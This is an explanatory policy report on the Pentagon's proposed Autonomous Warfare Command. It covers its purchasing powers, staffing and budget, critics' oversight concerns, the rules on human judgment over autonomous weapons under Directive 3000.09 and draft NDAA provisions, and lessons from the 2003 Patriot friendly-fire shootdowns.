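Cyber Command started much smaller. In the NDAA for fiscal 2016, Congress let its commander spend up to $75 million a year on equipment and services for cyber operations, with the equivalent of ten full-time acquisition staff. The authority was due to expire in 2021. Lawmakers evidently wanted to see how the command used a modest sum first. They later extended it, and in the NDAA for fiscal 2022 they gave the commander control over planning and budgeting for the whole cyber force. That control took full effect with the fiscal 2024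 budget and covered about $2 billion a year.

Cyber Command got its first powers to buy equipment while it was still a sub-unified command, more than two years before it became a combatant command in 2018. So an organization doesn't need four-star combatant status to buy its own. This weakens one possible reason for making Autowarcom a combatant command, though that status may still help in disputes with the services.

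Neither command is a close match for Autowarcom. "Special operations-peculiar" works as a limit because few soldiers outside special operations need a helicopter with a refueling probe. Drones have no equivalent limit, since ordinary infantry squads now carry them. Autowarcom would be taking over the services' everyday equipment if it bought every small drone, but it would have little to do if it bought only what no service wanted.

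The sums would also be much larger. The $54 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous warfare in 2026 is about four times Special Operations Command's annual budget. Cyber Command took about eight years to go from $75 million a year to control of roughly $2 billion. Hegseth wants Autowarcom to start work with service-like authorities within a year of announcing it.

Autowarcom would also differ from Special Operations Command in whom it buys for. Special Operations Command buys mainly for its own units. If it buys a bad radio, its operators complain to their own commander, who can fix the problem. Autowarcom would buy largely for units under Central Command, Pacific Command and the rest, so the buyer and the user would still work for different four-star officers. That is part of the separation Hegseth says he wants to end. Purchasing powers like Special Operations Command's would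 not end it, though he could reduce it by posting Autowarcom teams to the other commands or by giving those commands money of their own.

### Speed, waste and contractors

Critics think the speed will weaken oversight. Turse argued in The Intercept on 8 October 2026 that Hegseth had designed the command's purchasing powers to thwart effective oversight. He quoted an unnamed former Pentagon official who said to "expect a fiasco financially". A second unnamed former official worried instead that resistance inside the Pentagon would wear the project down.

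Turse named only one critic of the command, Gabe Murphy, a policy analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against government waste. Murphy said the command's purpose was to remove "the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need" by sending untested weapons into combat. *Pentagon under Hegseth plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Turse's article, includes a longer quotation in which Murphy added that this would waste a great deal of money and endanger troops. Hegseth's office did not answer The Intercept's questions.

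Murphy overstated this by presenting it as Hegseth's own admission. Hegseth suggested testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible and said the purpose was to improve them faster. How worrying this is depends on the weapon. If an experimental scouting drone crashes, the crew loses a cheap machine and some reconnaissance, but if an experimental interceptor fails, the drone it was meant to stop hits the base. Combat trials are also riskier when there is less testing beforehand, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its agency-wide testing of major weapons.

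The Pentagon argues that delay also does harm. Hegseth wrote in June that America's adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year. West said in the November announcement that the drone manager's office exists to "cut through red tape". If the drone company in the example has to wait a year for a working radio, it fights without one for that year, and auditors don't record that harm as waste.

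Careful review doesn't guarantee a good result either. The Joint Tactical Radio System, meant to let all the services talk to each other, passed reviews for 15 years and cost about $6 billion before the Pentagon canceled its main effort, according to defense strategist Sara Muiños in Soldier Systems. Engineers had warned at the start that the technology wasn't ready, and each service kept adding demands. Muiños thinks the program lasted so long because no single leader had the power to stop it, but the drone manager has that power.

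Muiños also cites government auditors who found $49.3 billion of cost growth across 30 major programs, with an average of nearly 12 years to deliver a first usable version. But the drone manager's portfolio doesn't include programs of that size, and a small drone would not take 12 years to deliver.

Hegseth's June memo contains some of the best evidence for the critics. Under the ordinary process, the people who request, fund, test and approve a weapon tend to have different superiors. That is slow, but it gives several people a chance to notice a mistake. Hegseth gave most of these jobs to one manager. He also told every part of the Pentagon to coordinate with the manager before discussing these programs with Congress, and gave the manager authority to decide what information about them is secret. An Army general who thinks a drone is a waste of money would have to check with the drone's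 main sponsor before telling lawmakers. The manager must report to Feinberg monthly and brief him in person every quarter, but this oversight is also internal to the Pentagon.

The complaints about contractors mostly concern Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in the same speech. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and former House speaker Newt Gingrich lead the study, which is meant to identify the technologies the military will need. Anduril signed an Army deal in 2026 worth up to $20 billion, and SpaceX has won billions for its part in the Golden Dome missile defense system, according to reporting by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny.

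The project's 17 other board members include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and Bing West, a former assistant defense secretary and Owen West's father. Forster (2026) reports in *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* that a lawsuit has since accused the project of self-dealing.

Project Meridian is not part of Autowarcom, and its members will not sign the command's contracts. But if the 120 days began with the speech, their report is due in late January 2027, while Owen West's team is deciding what the command should buy and how. Luckey would be recommending technologies to a buyer whose needs overlap heavily with Anduril's products. His recommendations may be right, since drone makers know the technology well, but someone without a stake in them needs to check.

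When Congress gave Special Operations Command its purchasing powers, it also required the command to have its own inspector general to audit its contracts. Hegseth's June memo gives the drone manager lawyers, a hiring authority and priority on military aircraft, but no inspector general. Congress could attach the same condition to any purchasing powers it grants Autowarcom.

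## Staff, forces and money

By early December 2026 Hegseth had not said publicly where Autowarcom's headquarters would be, how many people would work there or which units would belong to it. None of the milestones that Vincent listed from the November memo would directly settle these questions. The headquarters site may be the most sensitive question, since choosing one for Space Command set off a years-long dispute. However, a new command can start work in borrowed offices before a site is chosen.

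The most likely core of the staff is the people already doing the work in Project Agincourt, the drone manager's office, DAWG and the task force for defending against small drones. Most of them work on buying, testing or planning. A combatant command also needs people for intelligence, logistics, communications and legal advice, as well as forces.

### Preparing drone units or directing them

Autowarcom could follow either of two existing models. Special Operations Command usually hands a trained SEAL team to the commander of the region where it will fight, while Strategic Command keeps control of the nuclear forces it would use.

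Suppose Autowarcom had a unit that launches long-range attack drones. Under the Special Operations model, the unit would go to the Middle East and take orders from Central Command, while Autowarcom supplied new software and, in time, a replacement unit. Under the Strategic Command model, Autowarcom would decide from its own headquarters when the drones took off and what they hit, perhaps in several regions at once.

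Directing the drones would take many more people to watch the battle around the clock, choose targets, consult lawyers and keep the drones away from Central Command's aircraft. Two four-star officers would also share responsibility for one battlefield, which regional commanders would probably resist.

Hegseth has not publicly chosen between the two. The approved mission leans toward preparation, and so does the work of the Army headquarters that is to serve as the command's Army component.

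### The Army's autonomy command

Within a day of Hegseth's speech, the Army began creating the component he wants from every service. On 1 October Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, signed a memo ordering the vice chief of staff to establish the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reported the order the next day. Telle named no leader, site or opening date, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

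On 13 October General Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, announced that FASCOM was the new name of the existing Futures and Concepts Command, which shapes the Army's future force (Sampson 2026, *LaNeve to industry*). *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers 2026) identified it as the Army's component under Autowarcom.

Renaming a headquarters is quick and provides an existing staff and offices. But that staff was already responsible for working out how the whole Army, including its tanks and artillery, should fight in future. LaNeve now wants them to develop concepts that "harness autonomous capabilities across all warfighting functions", according to Newsroom America's *Army Redesignates Futures Command as Autonomy Command at AUSA 2026* (2026). That work is useful, but very different from commanding drone crews in the Middle East.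 Unless the Army adds forces, FASCOM would mainly supply Autowarcom with planners.

Telle also reorganized how the Army buys autonomous systems. He ordered a new portfolio acquisition executive for autonomy, in addition to the Army's existing six executives, with sole authority over its priority autonomous systems. By fiscal 2028 he wants the Army to be buying and fielding several types:

- artillery, rocket and missile systems
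- combat vehicles
- boats that carry supplies
- machines that clear minefields and other obstacles
- systems for reconnaissance and finding targets
- drones and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft.

Some of these ground robots and boats are probably also in the Pentagon drone manager's portfolio. Hegseth outranks Telle, so the drone manager should prevail in a disagreement, but the people running an Army robot program may have to satisfy two offices. There may even be a third, because the Army set up an office for autonomy in weapons programs earlier in 2026, and Scanlon found nothing in the memo or the Army's announcement to indicate whether it would move under the new executive.

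### Career fields for robotics

Project Agincourt's instructions on robotics jobs were due to reach all the services by 4 December. The Army and Marine Corps call enlisted jobs military occupational specialties, and the Navy calls them ratings.

The Army already had two suitable jobs. Enlisted soldiers can become tactical unmanned aircraft systems specialists (code 15X), a role the Army described in August as its newest. Warrant officers, technical experts who rank between sergeants and lieutenants, can become robotics technicians (code 390A). Telle ordered the Army to add positions for both to "all applicable Army units".

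An official position matters because the Army assigns replacements by position. If a company's best drone pilot is officially listed as a rifleman, then when he leaves, the Army sends another rifleman, who may never have flown a drone. With a 15X position, the company can ask for a trained replacement.

Producing experienced leaders will take longer. The services promote their sergeants from within, so a recruit who enters a new field in 2027 may need ten years or more to become one of its senior sergeants. The Army can shorten the wait by transferring people who learned to fly drones in other jobs. But neither 15X nor 390A leads to the ranks from which presidents choose four-star officers, so for a long time Autowarcom's commanders will probably come from older fields such as aviation and infantry.

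### Where the people would come from

New job codes do not add people to the military. Congress sets the size of each service every year, and unless it allows more troops, each new drone position has to replace another. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) identified this as one of the main obstacles to Autowarcom. Force structure means the number and types of units in the military.

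Suppose an infantry brigade has 30 drone pilots, who find the enemy before its soldiers walk into an ambush. Assigning the pilots to Autowarcom would give it a drone unit, but the brigade would lose its scouts and have to ask another command for help. The Army could train 30 of the brigade's riflemen as additional pilots, but the brigade would then be short of about a platoon of infantry.

The same problem applies to whole units. The defense secretary assigns the services' units to combatant commands, so Hegseth could give Autowarcom an existing drone battalion. But that battalion probably already has a place in the war plans of Pacific Command or European Command, whose commander would want something in return.

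Shortly before the Quantico speech, however, the Army ordered a unit in Europe that had specialized in drone warfare to become a traditional infantry battalion again, according to the Associated Press. A group of lawmakers from both parties asked the Army to explain. The Army may have had a good reason, since drone specialists are of limited use for holding a town. But the order is a warning to Autowarcom's planners that a service can support drones in general and still want its soldiers back for other work.

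Telle's memo also makes large drone units under a separate command less likely. He told the Army staff to work out how autonomous systems fit into at least six existing types of unit: aviation, armor, artillery and missiles, supply and maintenance, engineers, and training. If that succeeds, drone specialists will be spread across the Army. Autowarcom could still train them, set common standards and supply their equipment, but commanding them would be much harder, because each would also belong to a tank battalion or an engineer company with its own commander and mission.

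### One more four-star post

Autowarcom needs senior officers while Hegseth is cutting their posts. At Quantico he doubled an earlier 10 percent cut in general and admiral posts to 20 percent and gave the services until 1 January 2027 to finish. The Associated Press put the number of such posts at roughly 800, so about 160 would go. The Pentagon is supposed to have chosen Autowarcom's commander by 7 January 2027, six days after the deadline for the cuts.

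The command would add other senior officers besides its commander. A combatant command usually has a three-star deputy and several one- and two-star officers who run parts of the staff, and each service component needs a leader. The Army has probably avoided adding a general's post by renaming a headquarters that already had one. The other services may well do the same.

Federal law (10 U.S.C. 525 and 526) limits the number of generals and admirals in each service, with lower limits for the top ranks. A separate allowance covers about 230 joint posts, which serve the military as a whole, and the defense secretary decides which posts to count under it. A combatant commander holds a joint post. If Hegseth counts Autowarcom's commander under this allowance, an admiral can take the job without using one of the Navy's own four-star places.

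Four-star rank is tied to the post an officer holds. The president designates a position as important enough to carry the rank, and an officer whom the Senate confirms for that position generally holds the rank while serving in it. The president would therefore have to designate the Autowarcom post as a four-star position and nominate someone to fill it.

These legal limits are unlikely to stop the appointment, because Hegseth's cuts leave more room under them. His own policy is stricter than the law. In May 2025 he ordered a cut of at least 20 percent in active-duty four-star posts, so under that policy he would have to close another post to offset a new one. But he can make an exception, because he set the policy himself.

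The Senate may be a bigger obstacle. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so if the nomination arrives around the 7 January deadline, a Democratic Senate will consider it. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy combat pilot, has accused Hegseth of "purging a generation of great leaders". His criticism is about the officers Hegseth removed, so it might not extend to a respected nominee.

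### The $54 billion request

Autowarcom has no budget of its own yet. The Pentagon drew up its fiscal 2027 request in the spring, months before Hegseth announced the command, and asked for $54 billion for DAWG, roughly 240 times its previous funding. Including other budget lines, the Pentagon requested about $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to Inside Government Contracts.

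Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down a $53.6 billion request for what she calls the Drone Dominance initiative. The amount is so close to DAWG's that it is probably largely the same money:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones
- $13.5 billion for contested logistics, which means supplying troops while an enemy attacks the supply lines
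- $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, which lets machines work together
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel.

The last item comes closest to funding for building an organization, and by itself equals about a third of Special Operations Command's annual budget. The Pentagon could pay for a large headquarters with a fraction of it.

Hegseth expects to deal with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", and millions in later years. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target. At $20,000 each, the $16.9 billion for unmanned systems would buy 845,000 of them if the Pentagon spent all of it on them. To buy millions, the Pentagon would need much cheaper drones or several more years of similar budgets.

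### Where the reconciliation bill stands

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but the House and Senate must first agree on a budget resolution that sets its limits. President Trump asked for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027 and wanted $350 billion of it to come through reconciliation.

On 14 October Hegseth said he was seeking roughly $50 billion from reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, noting that the budget request does not establish that they are the same money. The two sums probably overlap heavily, because they are similar in size and Myers reported that the money to start Autowarcom was to come from a reconciliation bill. If they are the same money, about nine-tenths of DAWG's request depends on that bill.

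The bill was in serious trouble by November. House Republicans had proposed a version in July with $60 billion for defense, and the House had adopted its budget resolution by two votes (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). The Senate had not voted on a resolution before the midterm elections. Even if Congress approved the full $60 billion, Hegseth's $50 billion for autonomous systems would take five-sixths of it.

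Other programs have a strong claim on the same money. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He thought a smaller one would have to deal with the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Drones would then have to compete with replacements for the missiles used in Iran. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* reported that John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, called it an "open question" whether his party had the votes for a large package.

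Republicans lose control of Congress in January, so they have only until then to pass the defense package. Hegseth called the session between the election and the new Congress "critically important" and still wanted at least $350 billion. But some Pentagon officials were working with congressional committees on a smaller budget, according to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026). Autowarcom's planners would be wise to prepare for a smaller budget too.

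### What the appropriations committees proposed

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its regular defense spending bill on 16 November. The committee moved into the regular budget nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money. Its summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force.

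An extra $3 billion would be about 13 times DAWG's earlier funding but less than 6 percent of the request. It would buy 150,000 attack drones at $20,000 each, with nothing left for software, spare parts or staff. DAWG could still run a large program on that money, but it could not supply the whole military.

The committee also spread the drone money across the services so that adapting to drones would remain a priority for all of them. This complicates Hegseth's effort to bring scattered drone programs together. The services would receive the money first, and the drone manager would need the consent of congressional committees to move large sums of it elsewhere.

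Senators had practical objections to relying on one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argued that companies invest in factories when they can expect steady orders. It also pointed out that almost a year after the previous reconciliation law passed in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's money to contracts and other obligations.

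Another problem is that Congress often fails to pass appropriations before the fiscal year starts. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, which extends regular funding at about the previous year's level but does not extend programs that depend on reconciliation. The previous year's level for DAWG was $226 million.

Hegseth describes the $50 billion as a one-time investment to speed up development and production. One-time funding makes sense for machine tools and a first large stock of drones, but less sense for Autowarcom, whose mission is to sustain drones as well as build them. The command will have to pay for batteries, spare parts and staff every year.

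The House Appropriations Committee had approved its own defense bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27, with a total of more than $1 trillion, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The Senate committee's total was fairly close, at nearly $1.1 trillion, but the totals don't show how much each committee wanted for DAWG.

The table lists requests, authorizations and appropriations separately because only an appropriation gives the Pentagon money to spend. A request is a proposal, and an authorization in the NDAA approves a program and an amount but doesn't provide the money.

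| Stage | Amount for DAWG | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Received before the fiscal 2027 request | About $226 million | Already provided |
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | About $54 billion | Most of it probably depends on reconciliation |
| Authorized for fiscal 2027 | No confirmed figure | The Senate's NDAA was still a bill |
| Proposed by House appropriators | No confirmed figure | Committee approved its bill in June |
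| Proposed by Senate appropriators | $3 billion in additional funding | Committee bill, not law |
| Appropriated for fiscal 2027 | No confirmed figure | House and Senate had not agreed on a final bill |

Fiscal 2027 ends on 30 September 2027, the day before Autowarcom's target date. The money now before Congress would pay for drones and the year of preparation. The command's first full year would fall under the fiscal 2028 budget, and the Pentagon normally sends its budget request to Congress early in the calendar year. West and Strasiser will need at least a rough staff size and a provisional site by then, or Autowarcom may have to open with people and money borrowed from the services.

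## Human judgment over autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) regulates how weapons that choose their own targets are designed, tested, approved and used, but doesn't ban them. It applies to every organization in the Department of Defense, so it would bind Autowarcom from its first day.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them and steer itself to them.

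The operator has to choose a fairly specific target, such as one column of enemy tanks. A drone told to hunt for any tank of a certain model is autonomous because that instruction isn't specific enough.

A drone can cross this line easily. Take the drone company whose radio links the enemy had jammed. Engineers could help it in at least three ways, and the rules differ for each:

| Change to the attack drone | Category | Senior review |
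|---|---|---|
| A better radio, with the pilot steering all the way | Probably outside the directive, as a munition guided by hand | No |
| Software that flies the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software that searches an area and attacks the tanks it finds | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before use |

The last version is the hardest to jam because it needs no radio link after launch. Jamming therefore pushes designers toward autonomy, and a command that exists to adapt quickly will repeatedly face the review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

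The directive leaves out unarmed drones, mines, cyber operations and software that isn't part of a weapon. That last exclusion probably covers Maven, the targeting software used in Iran. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a missile strike there that killed 175 people at a school, most of them young girls. The school had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016, and the technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed a database that nobody had updated to reflect the change. If Baker is right, a rule about which machines may select targets would not have prevented the strike.

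### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper that called the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

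The phrase requires a person to assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, which can then operate on its own. It does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand or, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in March, a "human in the loop" who picks each target.

Suppose a commander studies a valley, concludes that only enemy tanks are there, and releases drones to hunt them for an hour. That could satisfy the directive even though nobody sees each tank before a drone hits it. But if a bus full of refugees drives into the valley after 40 minutes, the commander's judgment is out of date. The directive deals with this partly through limits on time and area. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the limits the commander intended has to stop or get further input from an operator. Operators also need a clear way to switch the weapon off.

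A flexible standard is reasonable for rules that cover both a ship's missile defenses and a drone over a city, but it makes violations hard to prove.

### Who reviews the weapons

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon has worked in realistic tests against an enemy who fights back, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

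Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this review but still need ordinary testing and legal review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Jammers and similar devices are also exempt. Most of the systems that the drone manager's office sent to Central Command were for stopping drones, and probably few of those needed the three officials' approval.

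Two parts of the directive fit poorly with Hegseth's plans. First, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. If engineers rewrite a drone's targeting software every few weeks, as Hegseth's idea of constant adaptation suggests, they could need new approval from the same officials several times a year. They might avoid this by seeking advance approval for a broad range of changes, but the reviewers would then be approving software that nobody had written yet.

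Second, the directive distinguishes fielding from "testing, exercises, or experiments". Hegseth wants to test weapons on the battlefield. A trial batch that attacks real enemy troops is in operational use on any ordinary reading, so it should need approval first. But a program office in a hurry could call it an experiment, and the rewritten directive should rule that out.

As deputy defense secretary, Feinberg can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The NDAA for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier law requires yearly reports to the defense committees through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the military has approved and deployed. The public learns much less, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about which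 weapons have gone through the review.

Autowarcom's place in this system is unclear. The directive gives the duties of a developer, such as testing, operator training and legal review, to the service secretaries, the heads of defense agencies and the commander of Special Operations Command. It treats other combatant commanders as users, who must use weapons as designed and may not modify them beyond what the reviewers approved. Autowarcom would fit both roles, as a combatant command that also develops weapons. The Pentagon could settle this by adding Autowarcom's commander to the list of developers.

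### A rewrite with no public result

The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, four weeks before the Quantico speech, but there was no public sign of a new version by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the update without publishing it. By law, it has to tell only the defense committees about any change, and it has 30 days to do so.

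In his order, Trump wanted to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also required rigorous testing and AI systems that people can monitor and correct. In the paragraph on the directive, he asked for AI that respects the chain of command but did not mention human judgment. An updated directive could meet his requirements and still weaken the senior review.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) asked how a faster process would prevent friendly fire, and whether DAWG had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that the ally would then close its bases to American forces.

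The Autowarcom mission and milestones that Vincent published contain nothing about Directive 3000.09, weapons reviews or human judgment. West and Strasiser may simply have taken the existing rules for granted in a one-page memo. But the services are already planning around the command without yet knowing which rules its weapons will have to meet in October 2027.

### The Senate committee's rules

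Hegseth can change a directive himself, but he can't change a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA for fiscal 2027 would put the review process into law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would also require systems to have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
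- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

These additions are more specific than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the committee kept. The records may be the most useful, because investigators can't assign responsibility for a bad strike without knowing why the weapon selected its target.

The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It gave the job of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent testing office, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Without more money, the office would probably have to rely heavily on tests run by others.

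The draft would bar the military from using AI or autonomy to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons in general, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

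The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Senator Mark Kelly, who introduced the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) on 4 June, a day before Trump's order, and then had a version added to the NDAA. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer treat the provision as Kelly's amendment, which would effectively override Trump's order by keeping humans involved in decisions to kill. Liang traces most of the text to a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial portions to Kelly's bill. Republicans on the committee accepted the provision. Kelly still voted against the NDAA because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran.

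The House Armed Services Committee's less prescriptive bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves most of the decisions to the department. Hegseth would keep much of his freedom to decide what human judgment means.

Both committees reported their bills on 15 June. In late October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include guardrails in the final NDAA, and the Senate version was still a bill in November. For now the 2023 directive is the main protection, unless an unpublished version has replaced it.

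### Buying a weapon and judging it

The committee that wants stricter rules also proposed a command for autonomous weapons. A staff member quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* said it would have "some test and evaluation authorities, and limited acquisition authorities". If Autowarcom gets both, its commander could define the need for a drone, buy it and oversee the tests of whether it was worth buying. The commander would be reluctant to tell Congress that an expensive drone had attacked the wrong targets in those tests.

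The senior review would limit this conflict, since none of the three officials would work for Autowarcom. But they would depend largely on test results from the organization that wants the weapon. They would not review exempt weapons, and the developer usually has to judge first whether a weapon is exempt. A panel of experts from across the Pentagon can advise developers on this when they ask. The independent testing office approves test plans only for major programs and others placed under its oversight. Hegseth kept major programs out of the drone manager's portfolio, so test plans for most small drones would not need the office's approval unless someone placed those drones under its oversight.

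There is also a good argument for a single command. The services already define their own needs, buy their own weapons and run many of their own tests, so some self-judgment is normal. With five services buying drones, the Marines may not learn of a fault the Army found in shared software until their own drones fail. Congress has to question several officials, each of whom can blame someone else. A single commander would have one set of test standards and one record of failures, and would find it harder to shift the blame. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense that members thought war was changing so fast that "we need some measure of centralization here."

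This is a convincing argument for having one responsible buyer, but a much weaker one for letting that buyer control the testing. Special Operations Command both develops and uses weapons, and the directive still requires its autonomous weapons to go through the senior review. Autowarcom could likewise buy drones for everyone while testers who report to someone else decide whether the drones work. That would cause some delay, mostly for weapons that attack without a human picking the target, where a mistake is worst.

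### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, points out that Autowarcom can draw on earlier experience with autonomous weapons. One of the most instructive older cases is the Patriot, an Army missile system that can detect, classify and fire at incoming threats largely by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

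On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, got no answer and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

The British military inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The computer's criteria for this kind of missile were very broad, covering weapons from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to headquarters and little information about other air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the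 computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

The Army then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April a battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was set to fire automatically, so it fired. It destroyed a US Navy Hornet and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

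In both cases, people were supervising the Patriot and could have stopped it. In the first, the crew decided to fire, but with a minute to act and little information besides the computer's, they had few reasons to overrule it. In the second, people made a decision without understanding that it would launch a missile. Both decisions fall short of what most people would mean by human judgment.

Friendly flights also far outnumbered the missiles that Patriot crews had to stop. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, and a crew that trusted every warning would have been wrong almost half the time. The same arithmetic applies to a base that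 uses automatic drone defenses while hundreds of American drones fly nearby.

A command like Autowarcom might have helped prevent the shootdowns by addressing the identification problem, which involved Army missiles and other services' aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that the problem had already appeared in training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. One commander with authority over both the Patriot's software and its links to aircraft would at least have had the power to fix it. With a shared incident record, every battery could also have received the details of the first shootdown within days.

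The training problem is different because the Army already controlled both the Patriot and its crews. Without a new command, it could have drilled the crews on false alarms and on what each automatic mode does, narrowed the computer's criteria to Iraq's weapons, and held back a battery until its communications arrived. But it needed someone with the authority to tell the Patriot's supporters that the crews trusted the system too much. Autowarcom would also need someone with that authority if it bought and tested its own weapons.

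Today a Patriot would probably be exempt from the senior review because it defends bases against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. The same exemption would cover many of the automatic defenses that Autowarcom is likely to buy. Operators' ability to supervise those weapons effectively would depend on ordinary testing and training, which the Senate committee would partly assign to the command.

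## How US Space Command was created in 2019

The United States has had two Space Commands. The Pentagon opened the first in Colorado Springs in September 1985, when the services were building up separate space organizations and no single commander directed them all. It warned of missile attacks and oversaw satellites that other commanders relied on. In the 1991 Gulf War, its satellites detected Iraqi Scud missiles as they launched, which gave people near the targets a few minutes to take cover.

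The first Space Command closed in the reorganization that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, set up Northern Command to defend North America and merged Space Command into Strategic Command on 1 October 2002. He argued that one headquarters should both detect a missile attack and plan the response. The merger also kept the number of combatant commands at nine, which was probably part of its appeal.

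One commander then had to divide his attention between space and nuclear weapons. General John Hyten, who led Strategic Command in early 2019, told senators that he cared "desperately about space" but that it would never be his first priority. He ranked it third, behind nuclear weapons and the systems for controlling them, according to Defense One's *Legislative Hurdle Delays US Space Command Stand-Up* (2019). Meanwhile, China, Russia and India were developing weapons that could destroy satellites, and Pentagon leaders had concluded that a war on Earth could spread into space.

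### Congress orders a sub-unified command

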